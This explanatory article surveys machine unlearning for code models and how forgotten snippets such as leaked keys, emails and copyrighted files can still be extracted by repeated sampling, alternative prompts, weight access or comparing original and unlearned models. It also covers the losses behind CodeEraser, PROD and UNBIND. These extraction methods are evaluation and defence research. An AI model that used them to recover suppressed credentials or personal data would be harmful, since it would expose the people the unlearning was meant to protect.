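# Recovering forgotten code from unlearned code models by adversarial extraction

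## Memorised code, unlearning and extraction

A code model is a language model trained to complete or write source code. Developers usually train one on a very large collection of public repositories, and the trained model can reproduce some of that code token for token. Somebody has good reason to withdraw some of the reproduced code, such as a file under a restrictive licence or a password left in a configuration script. Deleting the file from the training collection does not change a model that has already been trained. Machine unlearning changes the trained model, or its outputs, so that chosen snippets stop appearing but the model still writes other code about as well as before. The chosen snippets make up the forget set, and the retain set is the code on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. The model is called the original model before this change and the unlearned model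 after it.

Extraction means getting a model to output its training data, word for word or nearly so. An extraction test on an unlearned model checks whether someone can still recover a snippet the model was meant to forget. The result depends heavily on how hard the tester tries and which parts of the model they can access.

### Prediction, decoding and memorisation

A code model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a keyword, a bracket or part of a name. At each step it takes the tokens so far and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Sampled decoding draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so repeated queries can give different outputs. The probability of a continuation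 is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

The result of an unlearning test can depend on the decoding method. Suppose an unlearned model still has a 1% chance of producing a forgotten snippet each time it is sampled. A single greedy run may well miss the snippet, and the test would then record a perfect result. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives an adversary's chance of at least one success in $n$ samples as $1-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the chance on each attempt. With $p$ at 1%, about 300 attempts give the adversary a 95% chance of recovering the snippet.

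In *Scrub It Out!*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) count a string $s$ as memorised verbatim if $s$ directly follows some prefix $p$ in the training data and is the model's most likely continuation of $p$. In practice, testers use greedy decoding to approximate the most likely continuation. In the paper's example, the model is given a copyright line that names a developer and fills in the developer's email address.

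The prefix should come from the training data and should not already contain the answer. When Cooper and colleagues asked a model to repeat passages pasted into the prompt, it repeated text from inside and outside its training data at equal rates, so this kind of copying is not evidence of memorisation.

Models memorise only part of their training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that they memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences, with duplicated text more likely to be memorised.

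### What people want removed

Credentials and personal data are the most sensitive targets. Chu and colleagues ran a secret-detection tool over about 5.3 million Python files and found an email address, IP address, key or similar item in 939,665 of them, roughly 18%. They then measured memorisation in two small code models and found memorised sensitive segments in about 7% of the training data. There may also be a legal duty to remove personal data, since Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to have their data erased. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that whether this right applies to a trained model is still open to debate.

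A key is short and has to match exactly. It does not work if even one character is wrong, so an output that partly matches it is close to harmless, but extracting the full key even once in a thousand attempts means the unlearning has failed completely.

Copyrighted files are long, and a model can leak one without reproducing it exactly, for example by changing three variable names and keeping the rest. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, took 100 files from The Stack, a large public code collection, prompted the model with the first half of each and compared its output with the second half. They measured textual similarity because copyright protects expression, not ideas.

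The same benchmark includes 1,916 samples of insecure code covering 50 known types of weakness. A model could stop reproducing the original snippet and still write the same flaw in different code, so Jiang and colleagues average two scores, one for distance from the reference code and one from a static analyser, a program that looks for flaws in code without running it.

An outdated interface is even less like a single snippet, because calls to a deprecated function recur across many files by many authors. The aim is to stop the model from recommending them. Jiang and colleagues built this task from 3,449 samples over 252 software packages and checked for an exact match on the interface. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) adds a sensible filter, which keeps a test case only if the original model generates the old call. An adversary would gain little by recovering these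 calls, since old documentation is usually public. Recovery is a serious threat mainly for secrets and for proprietary or copyrighted files.

### Incidental forgetting after fine-tuning

*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) lists several approaches to extraction from code models. Some studies sample from an empty prompt and search the training data for matches, some supply a training prefix and check the continuation, and others target secrets. Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) used training prefixes in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, presented at MSR 2025, a conference on mining software repositories.

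Salerno and colleagues tested StarCoder2, a family of open code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters and public training data. From the Java part of that data they drew 1,000 spans of 300 tokens, each with more than three duplicates in the collection. They gave the model the first 250 tokens of a span, decoded greedily, and counted a success only if the next 50 tokens matched exactly. The 15B model completed 54.9% of the spans. After they fine-tuned it with three passes over 20,000 other Java files, the rate on the same test fell to 23.5%.

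Neither figure applies to a typical file, because the spans were heavily duplicated by design. Salerno and colleagues could control duplication in the fine-tuning data. With a 100-token prefix, the fine-tuned 15B model completed 7.5% of the spans that occurred once and 60.9% of those with more than three duplicates.

The drop from 54.9% to 23.5% is large for a procedure that nobody intended as a remedy, but it is not unlearning, because nobody chose what the model should forget and the loss was uneven. In the 15B model, extractable licence texts fell from 75.8% to 12.1% of the licence spans. Dictionaries and other hard-coded data, where one would expect to find credentials, fell only from 81.1% to 28.7%, so the procedure would have been least helpful to a developer who needed to remove a leaked key.

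The forgetting was also shallow. After fine-tuning, the 15B model completed 15.5% of the spans from a 100-token prefix and 23.5% from a 250-token prefix, so at least 80 of the 1,000 spans looked lost until the tester supplied more context. In the 7B model, tested with 100-token prefixes, the rate dropped from 39.5% to 1.5% after the first epoch and then climbed back to 11.0% and 11.6%. Salerno and colleagues had kept the tested spans out of the fine-tuning data. The model therefore did not relearn them from the text, and the likeliest reading is that a trace of many of them survived the first epoch. (Some of the rebound could be better prediction of Java in general. Salerno and colleagues attribute it to the model settling into the new data.)

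Fine-tuning also made the model leak its fine-tuning data. Given 250-token prefixes, the 15B model completed 88.8% of the most duplicated spans in that data. Chu and colleagues distinguish passive forgetting from unlearning, which deliberately modifies a model to remove specific samples. Bogen and colleagues similarly distinguish targeted unlearning from catastrophic forgetting, the unwanted loss of earlier learning.

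### Measuring what comes out

Chu and colleagues use two scores, both between 0 and 1. Memorisation Accuracy (MA) takes a training sequence of $N$ tokens and asks for the model's top prediction at every position after the first, always with the true preceding tokens as context:

$$\mathrm{MA} = \frac{\text{number of correct next-token predictions}}{N-1}$$

Extraction Likelihood ($\mathrm{EL}_n$) is stricter. The model writes a whole continuation of each prefix by itself, and $\mathrm{EL}_n$ measures the share of $n$-grams (runs of $n$ tokens) in that continuation that also occur in the true one. It averages this share over the $N-n$ prefixes whose true continuation has at least $n$ tokens.

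Their worked example is the 12-token comment "This file is part of EasyBuild created by the HPC team." Each row of the table below extends the true prefix by one token.

| True next token | Model's prediction | Shared 3-grams in the full continuation |
|---|---|---|
| file | program | 2 of 9 |
| is | is | 2 of 8 |
| part | part | 1 of 7 |
| of | of | 1 of 6 |
| EasyBuild | PyGithub | 1 of 5 |
| created | . | 0 of 4 |
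| by | by | 0 of 3 |
| the | the | 0 of 2 |
| HPC | VSC | 0 of 1 |
| team | team | – |
| . | , | – |

Six of the eleven predictions are right, so MA = 6/11 = 0.5455. For $n = 3$, the nine overlaps are 0.2222, 0.25, 0.1429, 0.1667, 0.2 and four zeros. They sum to 0.9818, so $\mathrm{EL}_3$ = 0.9818/9 = 0.1091.

The two numbers differ because measuring MA involves correcting the model after every mistake. The model gets "is part of" and "by the" right, as almost any model would, but misses "EasyBuild" and "HPC", the only words specific to this file. A model can therefore have an MA of 0.55 without leaking anything distinctive.

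Chu and colleagues deal with this by measuring the same scores on code the models never saw and using the averages as thresholds. Across five models, the MA thresholds range from 40.99% to 53.61% and the $\mathrm{EL}_3$ thresholds from 15.65% to 19.32%. The example scores just above every MA threshold and below every $\mathrm{EL}_3$ threshold. They treat a sample as forgotten only when both kinds of score are at or below their thresholds, but in their experiments they average the scores over a batch of samples, 32 by default. This criterion is weak for keys, because a batch can meet it when 31 keys are forgotten and one is still fully recoverable.

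The usual score for long targets is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the overlap of short token sequences between an output and a reference text. Unlike an exact-match test, it gives credit for near misses. In the MSR study, the 15B model's exact-match rate fell from 54.9% to 23.5%, but its BLEU fell only from 0.790 to 0.618, so the model probably still reproduced parts of much of the code it no longer reproduced verbatim. But text that merely looks like ordinary code also raises BLEU, so a middling score is hard to interpret without a comparison.

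An exact span is an unbroken run of output tokens that matches the forgotten snippet exactly. Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *UNBIND*, query the model repeatedly and count the forgotten snippets for which it outputs exact spans of at least 50 and at least 100 tokens. The 50-token threshold matches the target length in an established set-up. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a 50-token prefix followed by a 50-token target as the common set-up.

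Extraction tests on short spans overstate memorisation because a model can predict some text it has never seen. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, a language model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages from before and after its training cutoff. It completed 10-token targets exactly for 7.54% of the passages in its training data and for 1.84% of the later passages, which it could not have memorised. Predictable text therefore accounted for about 24% of the apparent extraction rate. For 50-token targets, the two rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

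A long match can be weaker evidence of memorisation in code than in prose. Before any fine-tuning, the 15B model in the MSR study already completed 30.0% of the most duplicated fine-tuning spans, at 50 tokens each, although StarCoder2's developers had excluded such files from training. When Salerno and colleagues sorted a comparable set of completions from the 3B model, 107 of 120 were licence texts, which appear in nearly the same words in countless files. Length is a proxy for improbability, so a random key of a dozen tokens is far stronger evidence of memorisation than 50 tokens of licence header.

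### What the adversary can reach

The same unlearned model may be safe against one adversary and open to another. Four levels of access cover the cases that matter:

- Prompts only. The adversary sends text and reads the output. In the MSR study's formal version of the attack, the adversary receives a prefix, may query the model but not inspect its weights or internal activations, and wins by naming the true suffix.
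- Prompts with token probabilities. The adversary also sees how likely the model made each token, and can score a guess without waiting for it to appear.
- The weights. The adversary can read the model's internal activations, train it further, or switch off any component that the developer attached to it. Anyone who downloads an open model is in this position.
- Both the original and the unlearned model. The adversary can compare the two and look for places where their behaviour differs. The original model alone would yield the snippet to somebody who knew what to ask for; the comparison may show what to ask for. This happens when a developer replaces a public release with an unlearned version and old copies stay in circulation.

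A model's probabilities can reveal much more memorisation than its outputs alone. Cooper and colleagues computed the probability that Llama 3.1 70B assigns to passages of *The Da Vinci Code*, and used a later book by the same author to set the threshold for memorisation. They found that 68.5% of the novel was memorised, but only 12.3% would come out verbatim, with 95% certainty, within 100,000 queries. The rest of the memorised text was detectable from the probabilities, but someone who could only sample outputs could not reliably extract it within that limit. They conclude more generally that a failed extraction is not evidence that a model hasn't memorised the text, because another prompt, decoding rule or score might have succeeded.

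Extraction also differs from membership inference, which tests only whether a given snippet was in the training data. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts*, define the task for an adversary who already has both the prefix and its true completion. Their method makes small changes to the prefix without changing what the program does, then checks whether the model's completions stay stable, as they tend to for code from the training data. They regard an exact match alone as a poor signal, since a large model may complete common code correctly without having seen it and may write something different for code that it did see. Successful membership inference can matter in a licence dispute, but it recovers no code because the adversary already has the snippet.

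### Suppression, erasure and the retrained reference

Suppression makes a model unlikely to output a snippet, whether or not the model still holds a trace of it. Erasure removes the trace, so that even full access to the model does not help to recover the snippet. If a test that uses only prompts fails to recover the snippet, the result does not show whether the snippet was erased or only suppressed.

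There is reason to expect that unlearning usually suppresses content rather than removing it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, notes that true removal often requires modifying all of a model's parameters, which scales badly and may harm utility, and that irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that suppression can occur without removal. The information an observer can get from the outputs depends on the decoder, which turns internal activations into token probabilities. A method can make the decoder insensitive to the sensitive content while leaving unchanged the information in the activations, which depends on the rest of the network.

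Some unlearning methods are designed only to suppress memorised code. Shan and colleagues define unlearning by how the model behaves while their intervention is active, and they leave the weights unchanged. An adversary with the weights can therefore run the model without the intervention.

Suppression may be adequate for a model behind an interface that returns only text. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) likewise ties the levels of unlearning to the adversary: suppression holds against someone who can only send ordinary prompts, while true forgetting requires the model to behave like one trained from scratch without the forget set.

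The retrained reference is a model trained in the same way as the original but without the forget set. Its extraction rate is the right target for an extraction test. That rate is seldom zero, because a retrained model will still write the standard licence header and the obvious loop, which it learned from other files. If an unlearned model reproduces a snippet no more often than the retrained reference does, that test has found no remaining influence of the snippet. Bogen and colleagues put the field's phrase "gold standard" in quotation marks because retraining guarantees only that the removed files did not shape the parameters, and the outputs may still resemble those files.

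Full retraining also takes too much compute for most experiments, so researchers build the reference on a smaller scale. Shan and colleagues start from a pretrained code model and fine-tune two versions with low-rank adaptation, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. Only one version is trained on the forget set. Jiang, Dong and colleagues likewise train their model on the copyrighted and insecure snippets first, so that there is something to forget. Both designs let the experimenter control when the model was last trained on the snippet. But if the pretrained model had already memorised some of the same public code, the reference has memorised it too, and matching the reference would not mean that the code is gone.

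## How gradient-based unlearning makes a snippet unlikely

Most unlearning methods train the original model a little further, with a loss that makes the forget set less likely. A loss is a number that training reduces by adjusting the model's parameters. In ordinary training, the loss is the negative log-probability of the true next token, so reducing it makes that token more likely. Work on unlearning for code mostly starts from four losses developed for prose models before 2025: gradient ascent, DPO, NPO and FLAT.

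### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent needs only the forget set. It flips the sign of the ordinary loss, so each update lowers the snippet's probability. If $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to snippet $y$ after prompt $x$, the loss is the average over the forget set of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}} = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The hope is that running training in reverse on a snippet roughly undoes the original training on it.

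Reversing the training gradient causes trouble because the updates grow as the target token becomes less likely. For a single token with probability $p$, the derivative of $\log p$ is $1-p$ with respect to that token's own logit, and minus the other token's probability with respect to any other logit. An unlearning update therefore lowers the target's logit in proportion to $1-p$ and raises the other logits by the same total, with most of the increase going to tokens that were already likely. Ordinary training raises the target's logit by the same factor, which shrinks toward zero as the target's probability approaches 1. In unlearning, the factor grows from 0.01 when the target has a probability of 99% to 0.5 at 50% and 0.99 at 1%. At that point the model rarely outputs the token, but each further step still pushes its logit down at nearly full strength. Since $\log p$ has no lower limit,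 training never converges, and the updates keep changing parameters that the model also needs for everything else.

Gradient ascent can ruin a model, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, then made it forget some of them. When the model had to forget 1% of the data, gradient ascent brought it closest to a reference model retrained without that data at the sixth update, then made it much worse. At 5%, the model's utility soon fell to zero and it wrote gibberish. The usual remedy is to stop early, but they found no consistent point at which to stop.

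Adding a retain term, the ordinary loss on the retain set, solves part of the problem. On the 5% task, *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a utility of 0.00 after gradient ascent alone and 0.56 with a retain term, compared with 0.62 for the original model. A statistical test still easily distinguished both unlearned models from the retrained reference.

Researchers were still trying to fix gradient ascent in 2025. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) attributes exploding gradients to the unbounded loss and replaces it with a loss that reaches zero once all tokens are equally likely. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) keeps gradient ascent but changes its training targets.

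### DPO with template answers

Gradient ascent gives the model nothing to write in place of the snippet. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which developers normally use to train chat models towards answers that people prefer, can supply a replacement. Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, the forgotten snippet $y_f$ and a template answer $y_e$ such as "I don't know". The loss compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

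$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_e \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_e \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_f \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_f \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which rises from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant the developer sets. Each update makes the template more likely and the snippet less likely, and the updates get weaker as the gap between the two widens.

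The loss depends only on that gap, so training can reduce the loss largely by making the template more likely. This mainly requires changing the model's prediction of the first token after the prompt. Its predictions after the snippet's own opening tokens may change much less, which is a good reason to test such a model by supplying those tokens.

DPO can also spread the template to prompts unrelated to the forget set. Zhang and colleagues' DPO models answered commonsense questions with "I don't know". This would be worse in a code model, because an English sentence is rarely the right continuation of a half-written function.

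### NPO

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is DPO without the template. Let $r = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the snippet's probability relative to the original model. Zhang and colleagues define the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma(-\beta \log r)$$

This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $2\sigma(\beta \log r)$, a weight that shrinks as the snippet becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is 1.00 at $r = 1$, so the first NPO update is identical to a gradient-ascent update. The weight falls to 0.89 at $r = 0.1$ and is still 0.67 at $r = 0.001$, when the snippet has become a thousand times less likely. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes NPO as a stabilised form of gradient ascent, which seems right.

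Over a long run, the weight keeps the model closer to the original. For a simple logistic-regression model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the original grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. On TOFU, NPO with a retain term was the only method that met their statistical criterion for forgetting 10% of the data while keeping most of the model's utility.

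Because $r$ refers to the whole snippet, the NPO weight can become tiny while the code is still recoverable. Suppose unlearning lowers the probability of each token in a 1,000-token file from 99% to 90%. The file as a whole is then about $10^{41}$ times less likely, and the NPO weight has dropped to about 0.00015. But every token is still by far the most likely choice, so greedy decoding from the true prefix would reproduce the rest of the file. In practice, the small weight slows unlearning less than this calculation suggests, because AdamW, the optimiser that Zhang and colleagues used, largely rescales its updates to compensate for a uniformly small gradient.

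NPO also works less well on short answers. Fan and colleagues split the TOFU forget set by answer length and scored how closely the NPO model matched the retrained reference, with 1 as the best score. The longer half scored 0.81 and the shorter half 0.58. In a separate comparison, answers that the original model had strongly memorised scored close to zero. A leaked key is usually short, and one that can be extracted is usually strongly memorised too.

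The SimNPO variant drops the comparison with the original model and uses the average log-probability per token. It raised the overall score on the 5% task from 0.79 to 0.99 with almost no change in utility. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) found a much worse trade-off. It reported that without the comparison, SimNPO often moved the model far from the original and greatly reduced its utility, even with a retain term.

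These losses are still in use. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) counts NPO as one of two state-of-the-art approaches, and *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) evaluates SimNPO. According to *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (2025), the best way to weight the updates remains an open question.

### FLAT

FLAT, short for "forget data only loss adjustment", also pairs each forgotten snippet with a template answer, but needs neither retain data nor a copy of the original model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning via Loss Adjustment with Only Forget Data*, derive it from the f-divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. Let $P_e$ and $P_f$ be the average probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of the template and of the forgotten snippet. For the Kullback–Leibler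 (KL) divergence, one member of the family, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FLAT}} = -P_e + e^{P_f - 1}$$

FLAT averages token probabilities, while the other three losses use their logarithms. Its gradient with respect to a target token's logit is therefore proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability, and goes to zero as $p$ does. The table below gives the gradient each formula implies for a one-token snippet that the original model predicts with 99% probability. The FLAT entry includes only the forgetting term.

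| Current probability of the token | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | FLAT, KL version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.0004 |

All three methods make small updates at first on a strongly memorised token. FLAT later nearly stops on its own, while NPO with this $\beta$ behaves much more like gradient ascent than its reputation for stability suggests. FLAT's weakness is its template, which has the same drawback for code as it does in DPO.

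### Why code suffers

Jiang and colleagues tried all four losses on copyrighted files before they designed their own method, PROD. Forget quality, which for this task is one minus the BLEU score, reached about 90%. Utility, the share of HumanEval programming problems that the model solves, fell by more than 60%. Some unlearned models refused to write code. Others repeated a frequent token such as a newline, or produced code with broken syntax.

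Forgotten and retained programs share most of their text. A proprietary Python file contains the same brackets, indentation, loop headers and import lines as millions of other files, and an unlearning loss over the whole file lowers their probability along with that of the parts unique to it. The model has no separate parameters for the opening bracket after `range` in this one file. Prose documents also share grammar, but a reader can tolerate an odd word, whereas a single missing bracket stops a program from running. Jiang and colleagues give a similar explanation, citing code's strict syntax, precise dependencies and exact execution semantics.

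The newline collapse is consistent with how gradient ascent changes token probabilities. At the forgotten positions, its direct effect is to move most of the probability taken from the target token to tokens that were already likely, especially the second most likely one. Chu and colleagues suggest instead that gradient ascent makes the distribution over the vocabulary more uniform, which may happen elsewhere in the model's output.

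A forget quality of 90% is weak evidence of successful unlearning under these conditions, since a model that writes only newlines would score 100%. The size of the utility loss is also partly due to the set-up. Jiang and colleagues chose each method's learning rate for its forget quality alone, which favours aggressive settings, and trained for ten epochs. The losses they define contain no retain term, although Zhang and colleagues had found that adding one improved both utility and forgetting on TOFU, up to a point. In Chu and colleagues' experiments, gradient ascent on 32 samples left Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open code model, with 71% of its HumanEval performance, which is a large loss but far from a total one.

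### CodeEraser

If the damage comes from making ordinary code less likely, an obvious improvement is to make only the sensitive part less likely. Chu and colleagues built CodeEraser on this idea and presented it at ICSE 2026, a software engineering conference. Their forgotten samples are up to 512 tokens long. A 20-token key makes up less than 4% of a sample that long, so ordinary gradient ascent acts almost entirely on code that doesn't need to be removed.

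CodeEraser first uses a secret-detection tool to split each forgotten sample into sensitive segments $s$ and surrounding code $c$. It then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(s) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}(c) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}(s, x^r)$$

The first term is gradient ascent on the sensitive segments. The second is the ordinary training loss on the surrounding code, which keeps that code likely. The third increases the KL divergence between the original and unlearned models' predictions on the sensitive segments and reduces it on retained samples $x^r$. Chu and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ and alternate epochs on forgotten and retained data. Both the KL constraint and the alternation come from earlier work on unlearning prose, such as *Unlearn What You Want to Forget* (2023).

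Like gradient ascent, the KL term that this loss applies to sensitive segments has no natural end point. Zhang and colleagues advise against maximising this divergence because a moderate, stable value gives better output. The loss also depends on a detection tool that matches known patterns, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the tool covers only a limited set of them. If it misses a password in a file, CodeEraser treats the password as surrounding code and trains the model to reproduce it.

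Chu and colleagues collected 50,000 samples with strongly memorised secrets, 10,000 for each of five models. Each run unlearned 32 of these samples, chosen at random, and used 32 non-sensitive memorised samples as the retain set. The results are averages over five runs. The table gives CodeEraser's results in per cent. MA is memorisation accuracy, and the reduction is an average over MA and three extraction scores.

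| Model | MA before | MA after | MA threshold | Memorisation removed | HumanEval performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeParrot-small | 99.74 | 18.69 | 45.57 | 90.82 | 102.10 |
| CodeParrot | 99.69 | 15.22 | 46.34 | 92.01 | 88.96 |
| CodeGen-350M-Mono | 99.25 | 45.13 | 48.79 | 82.96 | 96.78 |
| CodeGen-2B-Mono | 99.89 | 31.66 | 53.61 | 86.11 | 94.82 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 96.26 | 8.49 | 40.99 | 93.89 | 99.99 |

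*Scrub It Out!* reports in its introduction that the Qwen model kept 99.00% of its performance, but the underlying pass rates give 99.99%. Unlearning on that model took about 1,500 seconds for the batch, or 46.88 seconds per sample, and used around 200 GB of memory across four GPUs.

CodeEraser kept more coding performance than plain gradient ascent on all five models, though it removed less memorisation on the two CodeGen models. The evidence that it preserves coding performance comes mainly from small requests. On CodeParrot, performance held up with as many as 128 forgotten samples but declined noticeably at 256 and 512. Chu and colleagues leave requests on the scale of 10,000 samples to future work.

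### Low scores and resistance to extraction

Chu and colleagues infer that a sample resists extraction attacks once its scores fall below their thresholds for unseen code. CodeEraser brought every model's scores below that model's thresholds, so the strength of CodeEraser's privacy claim depends on this inference.

The thresholds are measured on ordinary code that the models had not seen. For Qwen, this code is two sets of short programming exercises. For the other models, it comes from recent repositories in languages such as Ruby and Rust that were absent from their training data. The thresholds are high because much of any program is predictable. A model that had never seen a particular random key would score close to zero on it, apart from any standard opening characters, because the rest is unpredictable. Email addresses fall somewhere in between, since many share a domain. CodeGen-350M-Mono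 counts as having forgotten its secrets with an MA of 45.13%, which would be alarmingly high for unseen keys. Thresholds measured on unseen secrets of the same kinds would be much fairer.

Averaging over the batch loosens the criterion further. On CodeGen-2B-Mono, the strictest extraction score, $\mathrm{EL}_{10}$, has a threshold of 6.28%, and CodeEraser's result was 6.05%. If two of the 32 secrets were fully extractable and the other 30 gave no match, the average would be 6.25% and the batch would still pass.

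Both kinds of score also depend only on the model's most likely output. Suppose an email address has five tokens, and unlearning leaves each correct token with a probability of 40%, just behind a wrong token at 45%. The top prediction is then wrong at every position, so MA on the address is zero and greedy decoding never produces it. An adversary who samples gets the whole address with probability $0.4^5$, or about 1%, on each attempt, so a few hundred attempts would probably recover it. Chu and colleagues measure the effort of unlearning until the batch reaches its thresholds. A developer who stops there may well leave some correct tokens just behind wrong ones, because the score improves as soon as a correct token is no longer the top prediction.

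A true prefix from the training data is normally among the best prompts for extracting a snippet from the original model. But CodeEraser directly lowers the secret's probability after that prefix, so another prompt may work better on the unlearned model. An adversary can try other prompts, which neither MA nor the extraction scores cover.

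## PROD and UNBIND, two methods built for code

None of the four older losses gives a code model anything sensible to write in place of a forgotten snippet. Jiang and colleagues designed PROD (probabilistic redistribution for output distribution) to provide a replacement, and presented it in 2026 at AAAI, a general AI conference. At every position in a forgotten snippet, PROD trains the model towards its own next-highest-ranked tokens. UNBIND, which Shan and colleagues released as a preprint in September 2026, changes the model's internal activations while it generates code and involves no further training.

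### How PROD builds its target

PROD first runs the original model over the forgotten snippet, with the true preceding tokens as context, and records the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each position. It then sets the logit of the true next token to minus infinity and applies softmax again. This reduces that token's probability to zero and redistributes it among the other tokens in proportion to their original probabilities.

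PROD then keeps the smallest set of remaining tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.8, drops the less probable ones and renormalises to get the target distribution $p_T$. Sampled decoding often uses the same cut, called top-p or nucleus sampling.

The table follows one position, with a vocabulary of five tokens. The last column is the gradient at the start of training, derived below.

| Token | Original probability | After removing the forgotten token | Target $p_T$, after the tail cut | Starting gradient |
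|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten token | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.625 | −0.575 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.375 | −0.345 |
| D | 0.015 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.015 |
| E | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.005 |

PROD has to remove the forgotten token before it cuts the tail. If it cut the tail first, the forgotten token would reach the 0.8 threshold by itself, so the cut would remove all four alternatives. Removing the forgotten token would then leave no token to train towards.

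Training uses the cross-entropy between this target and the model's current distribution. At one position, with $p_w$ as the current probability of token $w$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PROD}} = -\sum_{w} p_T(w) \log p_w$$

and PROD adds this up over the snippet. The derivative of a log-probability is the same as for gradient ascent. Because $p_T$ sums to one, the gradient on the logit $z_j$ of token $j$ is

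$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PROD}}}{\partial z_j} = p_j \sum_w p_T(w) - p_T(j) = p_j - p_T(j)$$

The gradient shrinks toward zero as the model approaches the target distribution. The model never reaches the target exactly, because softmax never outputs an exact zero. The loss cannot fall below the entropy of $p_T$. In the example, the loss starts at 3.19 and the entropy is 0.66.

For the forgotten token, $p_T$ is zero, so the gradient on its logit is its current probability $p$, compared with $1-p$ under gradient ascent. PROD's updates are therefore largest for strongly memorised tokens and become small once the model rarely outputs them, which is when gradient ascent does most of its damage.

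PROD's gradient also depends on one position at a time, whereas NPO's weight can become tiny for a long file that is still recoverable. A token whose probability has dropped only from 99% to 90% still gets a push of 0.90, however long the file is. In early experiments, Jiang and colleagues found that short snippets often needed more training steps, which the researchers attributed to a weak training signal.

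PROD computes the target from the original model and keeps it fixed. Jiang and colleagues report that when the target changed along with the model, the output tended to collapse to the most frequent token. The tail cut may contribute to this collapse. If token B's probability rose above 0.8 during training, a recomputed target would drop token C and give B a probability of 1, and the model could not recover C.

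### What the ablations found

Jiang and colleagues ran an ablation, varying the tail cut's threshold and removing the cut entirely to see what it contributes. The default threshold of 0.8 worked best, an aggressive cut at 0.2 gave some improvement, and no cut was worst.

A likely reason is that removing a token with probability $p$ multiplies every other probability by $1/(1-p)$. The factor is 10 in the example, so token E rises from 0.5% to 5%. Removing a token with 99.9% probability makes the factor 1,000. Nearly all of the tens of thousands of tokens in a real vocabulary are wrong at any given position, and without a cut, PROD would train the model to output them far more often.

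PROD also has an optional setting $\alpha$, which replaces the zero in the target with a negative number, $-\alpha p_o$, where $p_o$ is the forgotten token's original probability. Its purpose is to strengthen forgetting. The gradient on the forgotten token's logit becomes

$$p + \alpha p_o (1-p)$$

The added part is gradient ascent's gradient multiplied by $\alpha p_o$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $p_o = 0.9$, the push is still 0.90 when the token's probability has dropped to 0.1%. The loss no longer has a floor, and PROD loses its main advantage over gradient ascent.

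Jiang and colleagues reported in their 2025 preprint that positive values of $\alpha$ led to model collapse, and that larger values led to it faster. In the conference paper, they wrote instead that positive values help deepen forgetting, and did not mention collapse. The gradient supports the preprint's account. Both versions recommend $\alpha = 0$.

A small negative value has the opposite effect. At $\alpha = -0.125$, the lowest value tested, the gradient in the worked example reaches zero while the forgotten token still has a probability of about 10%. Greedy decoding would then avoid the token, but sampling would sometimes produce it.

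Shan and colleagues did not run PROD with its default settings when they tested it against UNBIND. They used $\alpha = 0.2$ and a top-p threshold of 0.9, and trained only low-rank adapter weights, for 10 or 13 updates. With 300 forgotten examples and 32 per update, that is little more than one pass over the forget set, whereas Jiang and colleagues made ten. A poor result for PROD in that comparison is therefore weak evidence of how it performs at its recommended settings.

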